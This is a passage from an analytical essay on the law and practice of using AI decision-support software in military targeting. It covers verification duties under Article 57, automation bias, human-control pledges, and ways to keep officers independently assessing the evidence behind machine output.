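The law of war applies whether or not the Pentagon classes a piece of software as a weapon. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If there is doubt about whether a place such as a school is serving a military purpose, Article 52 requires them to presume that it isn't. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds them too.

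"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so a headquarters with better tools has a greater duty. If software can compare today's satellite image of a building with an old one in a minute, a headquarters with the software will find it hard to excuse skipping the comparison. In this respect, AI-DSS can make the law more demanding and civilians safer.

The law is less clear about time pressure, which can reduce the checking expected of an officer. An officer who sees a launcher preparing to fire can't be expected to spend an hour on satellite images. But if a headquarters decides to strike 1,000 fixed sites in a day and then has no time to check them, it would be odd to let it cite a shortage of time that it created, at least for buildings that would still have been there days later. Article 57 doesn't specify how long checks should take, so a court would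 have to decide how much of the time pressure came from the enemy.

Verification must also address the right question and use evidence other than the claim being checked. An officer who sees a truck labeled "launcher, 90%" and confirms only that the confidence score is 90% has not checked whether the truck is a launcher. The reported check in Gaza had a similar fault, since it mainly confirmed that a target was male rather than that he was a militant.

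The duty falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, which clearly includes the colonel and probably his targeting staff. It is much less likely to include an engineer who changed a threshold months earlier with no attack in mind. So the law puts the burden on the people who receive the frame, and they can fulfill their duty only if they can examine how that frame was set.

Courts judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, even if that conclusion turned out to be wrong. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected the Soviet army to pursue him, which it mostly didn't. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on that one, because the danger as it had appeared to him could have justified the decision.

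This is a fair rule for people who must act on incomplete information, but it also means that whatever shapes a commander's information helps determine what the law regards as reasonable. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines how AI-DSS affect this standard when commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Suppose the software estimates two civilian deaths, the commander approves the strike, and thirty people die. If the estimate looked credible and he had no reason to doubt it, he may have acted lawfully. The analyst who relied on the software and the engineer who tuned it may also have acted reasonably, so thirty people can die even though everyone's conduct was defensible. Under army doctrine the commander still answers for the result, but that is a professional judgment rather than a criminal one.

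The standard could also come to favour deferring to the software. A commander who follows a well-tested system into a mistake can point to the test results. One who wrongly overrides it can offer only his own judgment, and there is a log of the advice he rejected. Even if both were equally careful, the second would probably fare worse in an inquiry, and officers are likely to notice this.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that lawyers have concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid relatively little attention to software that supports targeting. They challenge the idea that such software needs less regulation because it only assists a human. People use it to work out whether a target is lawful, what precautions to take and whether the expected harm is excessive, so it can affect whether an attack is legal even though it fires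 no weapons. Their submission to the United Nations, written with colleagues and published by the Asser Institute, also finds fundamental gaps in global governance. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* raises the possibility that militaries will use the promised accuracy of these "tools" to appear protective while using the law to justify destruction.

Dorsey and Bo seem right about the neglect, but the legal gap is narrower than it may sound. Article 57 makes no exception for decision support, so a commander who fails to verify a target has broken it whether the mistake came from a scout or from software. But without rules on testing, who may change settings and what records to keep, it may be impossible to establish afterwards whether the officers did everything feasible to verify the target.

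### What the pledges cover

Governments have responded to public worry mostly by promising human control. In June a Defense Department official told reporters that the duty to use AI lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official also said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator had always been in the loop. The directive calls for appropriate human judgment but does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

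Admiral Cooper promised during the war with Iran that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The main American account of the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026 also concerned this last step. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), though no written statement contained the agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), by Catherine Thorbecke, quotes China's version, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That wording is broad enough to include interpretation, but neither government has said that it does.

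These promises are worth having because a human who can refuse a strike will sometimes refuse a bad one. But officers could keep nearly all of them without ever checking the evidence behind the machine's description of a target.

The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. The draft also wouldn't stop software from interpreting radar tracks as incoming missiles, and a president with a few minutes to respond would have little besides that interpretation to go on.

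## Ways to keep a human reading, and what they cost

Besides promising human approval, a headquarters can change the order of work, the display, the staff or the training so that somebody assesses the evidence independently of the machine. Each of these changes takes time or reduces accuracy, and each can become a formality. Most of the evidence for them comes from hospitals, online volunteers and tests of language models, not from military headquarters.

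### Writing the human assessment first

The simplest change is to have an officer record an assessment before the software shows its own. For a truck half hidden under trees, the officer would watch a minute of unlabelled footage and type "launcher 40%, fuel truck 40%, something else 20%". The software would then display its label and store both assessments. The officer gives percentages because the headquarters can score them later, whereas "possible military vehicle" fits almost anything.

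In most experiments, people who made their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer were swayed less by wrong answers, though some experts then ignored right ones. People in a hurry may never look at the machine's answer. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 trauma clinicians simulated cases of badly injured children, with an AI recommendation that appeared only at the end of each case. In a third of the decisions, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's advice came first.

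If the machine's answer is one click away, an officer may type "vehicle" every time instead of giving a real assessment. Supervisors can spot this by checking how often the written assessments include specific details. They should probably keep any scores for these assessments out of personnel files, since officers who fear a bad score will write vaguer ones.

### Twenty readings for 200 assessments

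A busy headquarters could not do an independent reading for every assessment. In an invented example, its software produces 200 assessments a day and the staff have time for 20 independent readings, which would take five hours at 15 minutes each. Of the 200 assessments, 20 are wrong. There are also 20, not necessarily the same ones, that are high-stakes because they could lead to a strike or a move of the reserve.

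| | High stakes | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Low machine confidence | 4, of which 2 are wrong | 16, of which 6 are wrong |
| High machine confidence | 16, of which 1 is wrong | 164, of which 11 are wrong |

If the readers recognise every error they look at, the choice of 20 makes a large difference:

| How staff choose the 20 | Errors found, of 20 | High-stakes errors found, of 3 | What they miss |
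|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 on average | 0.3 on average | Most errors on any given day |
| By stakes | 3 | 3 | All 17 errors in assessments marked routine |
| By lowest machine confidence | 8 | 2 | All 12 confident errors |

Random choice does little to prevent mistakes, and on about one day in nine the human reader would find none. But it is the only one of the three methods that shows how often the machine is wrong overall. A month of random readings would be enough to estimate the 10% error rate to within two or three points, and might turn up a kind of error that nobody had thought to look for.

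If staff choose what to read by how much is at stake, they catch every serious error as long as they judge the stakes correctly. But if they judge the stakes from the software's own labels, a launcher mislabelled as a fuel truck goes on the routine list. They can reduce this problem by judging the stakes by location, for example by reading everything near a bridge the commander needs.

Having people review the outputs with the highest uncertainty finds the most errors. But an enemy who has tested his decoys against the detector will produce high-confidence errors, which this method never selects for review.

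A mixture seems sensible. Each day, staff could read ten high-stakes assessments, starting with the four low-confidence ones, then five uncertain routine assessments and five chosen at random. On average, they would find 4.7 errors, including 2.4 of the three serious errors.

None of these methods helps an officer find a launcher the software never reported, because it isn't among the 200. At the stricter threshold of the hypothetical detector, 30 missed launchers lay among about 9,900 unflagged objects, so an officer checking those at random would look at roughly 330 for each launcher found. The odds are much better just below the threshold, where the looser setting added 198 alerts, of which 20, or about one in ten, were launchers.

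### Filters that follow the commander's list

Staff could write the software's ranking rules from the commander's critical information requirements (CCIR). If the commander needs to know whether the armoured reserve has left its woods, a rule would move any tracked vehicle leaving those woods to the top of the screen. Staff would label each rule with the requirement it serves, making it easy to spot a rule that serves none.

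A log would record who changed a rule, when, and what the change did. When the contractor's engineer raised the colonel's threshold, a useful entry would have been "launcher alerts will fall from 288 to about 90, and we expect to miss 20 more launchers". A log with hundreds of trivial entries will go unread, so the software might notify the commander only of changes that raise or lower an alert count by more than a quarter.

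This idea is reasonable, but little evidence supports it. Somebody has to rewrite the rules whenever the commander revises the list. A filter that follows the list closely will also drop more of the exceptional information that no one could foresee when writing the list.

A display can partly make up for this by showing what the filter dropped. It could shade ground that no sensor has covered and show how many objects fell just below the threshold. Plotting all 198 of those objects would more than triple the number of launcher symbols on the map, and officers would soon switch the layer off.

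Showing the next-best explanation is less demanding, since "launcher 50%, fuel truck 35%" adds only a few words to an existing symbol. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers indirect support for showing it. A majority vote of 15 language models got 84.3% of its legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often discarded a correct minority answer. Some of that 98.4% is luck, because 15 guesses can cover many of the options in a multiple-choice question. Someone would also have to pick the right minority answer. A display can also satisfy a rule that requires an alternative by showing an implausible one, such as "launcher 50%, combine harvester 2%".

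### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In 2023, Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed a larger change he called evaluative AI. The person names the explanations worth considering, and the software gives evidence for and against each without recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts evaluative AI with the usual "recommend and defend" approach and links it to the data/frame theory of sensemaking.

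Le and colleagues built a version that gives each fact x a weight for or against a hypothesis h:

weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 80% of launchers show engine heat, compared with 40% of other objects. Heat then has a weight of log 2, or +0.69, in favour of a launcher. If 30% of launchers and 60% of other objects keep radio silence, silence has a weight of −0.69. The two weights cancel, so a single confidence score would not change. From that score, the officer could not tell whether the software had found no evidence or had found evidence on both sides. Displaying the weights separately would show the difference. Adding the weights is valid only if the facts are independent, so a video that entered the system twice would wrongly count double.

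In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, people who saw evidence on every price band agreed with the AI's wrong answers 53% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw a recommendation. But they also disagreed with its right answers more often, 24% of the time compared with 18%. Neither group was noticeably slower.

The AI in that experiment was wrong on half the questions, so any design that makes people follow it less looks better than it would with a more accurate AI. If the same rates held for a better AI, the evidence display would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong at least a quarter of the time. The display also did not protect participants from misleading evidence. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price band, and all the participants chose that band.

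Benk and Miller (2026) found no gain in accuracy in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and most had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. Over 200 assessments, that difference would come to just over an hour.

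The extra time did buy something. People who got recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI, while those who only explored evidence kept close to the unaided standard. Benk and Miller measured the standard with a quantity from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of real cases that a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower c means the person needs less evidence. An officer who accepts 70% of launchers and 10% of lorries has a c of 0.38, and one who accepts 80% and 16% has a c of 0.08. If half the vehicles are launchers, the first officer is right 80% of the time and the second 82%, but the second would strike 60% more lorries, which an accuracy score doesn't show. Adding an explanation to the recommendation lowered people's standard of evidence the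 most, so a headquarters shouldn't assume that explanations make its officers more careful.

Results under time pressure favour keeping a recommendation. In the study by Mastrianni and colleagues, trauma clinicians did not do significantly better with an AI summary of the patient's condition than without AI. When a recommendation followed the summary, their odds of being right were 1.8 times as high as without AI. The recommendation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because even the answers clinicians settled on before it was due were right more often in that setup (64%) than with the summary alone (55%).

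Evaluative AI also lets officers name one favourite explanation and read only the evidence for it. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning argue over the hypotheses, which would at least show officers rival explanations. It is a position paper without an experiment, and it assumes the models differ enough to argue usefully.

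### A second model or a second room

Running a second model to check the first is cheap and takes seconds, but it only helps if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both models, so the second model catches nine in ten of the first one's mistakes. If the correlation is 0.3, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured, 3.7% get past both, and the second model catches only about six in ten.

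Buying from a different supplier helps less than one would hope. In tests that read the models' internal states, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another way of reading the models, shared mistakes rose slightly.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. Better models may not fix this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors. All these tests used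 language models on text, so image detectors may behave differently.

A headquarters can find some of the mistakes two models share even when it doesn't know the truth. It could ask each model separately whether a column is larger than yesterday's and whether it is no larger. If a model's answer to both is yes, one answer must be wrong, and if this happens with both models, they share a mistake. The check misses shared mistakes when each model's two answers are consistent with each other.

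A separate staff cell needs far more people, perhaps three or four officers on every shift, but their errors are probably more independent than those of models. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. That comparison favours people, because the answer given by most of 100 people was counted as correct, even if most of them had made the same error.

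The cell would need raw feeds without machine labels, and the kind of direct access to the commander that Montgomery's young majors had. It would not be independent if it worked with the shared map on its wall. The commander may also trust the machine over the cell. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical commander who has trained with his AI assistant for years but has known his intelligence captain for only a few weeks. When the two disagree, he will probably trust the assistant. Hearing the captain first could reduce that risk. The article also suggests using the assistant as a constant "red team" that plays the enemy and attacks the commander's plan, but if the assistant runs on the same model that produced the battlefield picture, it will probably miss the same things.

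### Decisions that have to wait

Some decisions are hard to reverse, such as striking a building or committing the only reserve. The white paper on automation momentum proposes that commanders designate which decisions must not be rushed to keep pace with machines. As with the commander's critical information requirements (CCIR), the commander thinks about what matters before the pressure starts. The staff then know which decisions to slow down.

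Others have proposed similar stops. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval before any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons, and a justification that officers can trace to the data. Annett and Giordano also want mandatory human checks because they argue that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply when autonomy increases. genxtechwriter adds a "Chief Interpretive Officer", a general or admiral who would audit the machine's frames. That rank seems higher than necessary, since a deputy commander could do the job.

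Officers can sign off at an approval gate very fast, so a pause needs to include a task. At Minab, a useful task would have been to ask what the site would look like if it were a school, then check one source outside the target file. Emergency doctors have a similar practice, the diagnostic time-out, which Mastrianni and colleagues describe as possibly effective but slow.

If 20 teams divided 1,000 targets among them and spent ten minutes on each, they would need a little over eight hours. That delay is acceptable for fixed sites but not for a launcher about to fire, so the rule needs an exception for immediate danger. The rule is most likely to fail through this exception. If the staff record each use, the commander can see whether they are invoking it for most fixed sites, which would mean the rule has stopped working.

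### Practice without the system

Every other remedy depends on people who can still read raw evidence. The Cove calls the gradual loss of such skills "cognitive debt", compares it with the decline of map-and-compass navigation, and asks what happens when the system fails in battle.

The obvious way to keep staff interpreting the battlefield themselves is to run exercises partly without the AI system. For part of an exercise, staff would build the picture from individual reports. For another part, they would use the system with planted errors, to test who notices. This takes up exercise time, and the headquarters will look slow. If staff know when the system will be turned off, someone will print its map the night before, so instructors should cut the feed without warning.

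The evidence for classroom teaching about AI is weaker than one might expect. All West Point cadets study how to work with AI, which might explain why they followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians. But in Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed that advice. Benk and Miller likewise found that, although people who knew more about the task did it better, they lowered their standard of evidence just as much as others when they got recommendations.

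No one knows how much unaided practice is enough. A headquarters could find out by running a similar exercise without the system every six months and checking whether the score falls.

### Pfaff's measures of fit

An army that tries these remedies needs to know whether they work. Pfaff's test, fit with the environment, has three parts:

| Fit | What it asks | How staff could measure it |
|---|---|---|
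| Representation | Does the picture show what matters, in the right detail, with its uncertainty? | Compare flagged anomalies with those that independent readers find |
| Inference | Are the explanations plausible, consistent with what else the staff know, and good enough to act on? | List rival explanations, including "nothing unusual", and score how much evidence each explains, ignores or contradicts |
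| Adaptation | Do decisions turn out well, and do the picture and explanations improve with feedback? | Repeat all the scores each cycle and follow the trend |

The 20 daily readings would supply much of this data and show which remedy needs attention. If readers keep finding things missing from the picture, the filters are at fault. If the picture is complete but the explanations are poor, showing rival explanations is more likely to help.

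The scores themselves need care. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The hypothetical launcher detector has an F1 score of 0.46 at its looser threshold and 0.74 at its stricter one, even though the stricter one misses 20 more launchers. A commander who is more concerned about missing launchers than about wasted work should therefore use the looser threshold, despite its lower score.

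Pfaff also wants to measure "cognitive resonance", a score from 0 to 1 for how well the system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Commanders do need software they can work with, but software that only confirmed what they already believed would score a perfect 1. A headquarters should therefore also count how often an independent reading changed a decision. If 600 readings in a month have changed nothing, either the system is very good or the readers have stopped making their own assessments. Planting a few errors and checking whether the readers catch them would show which.
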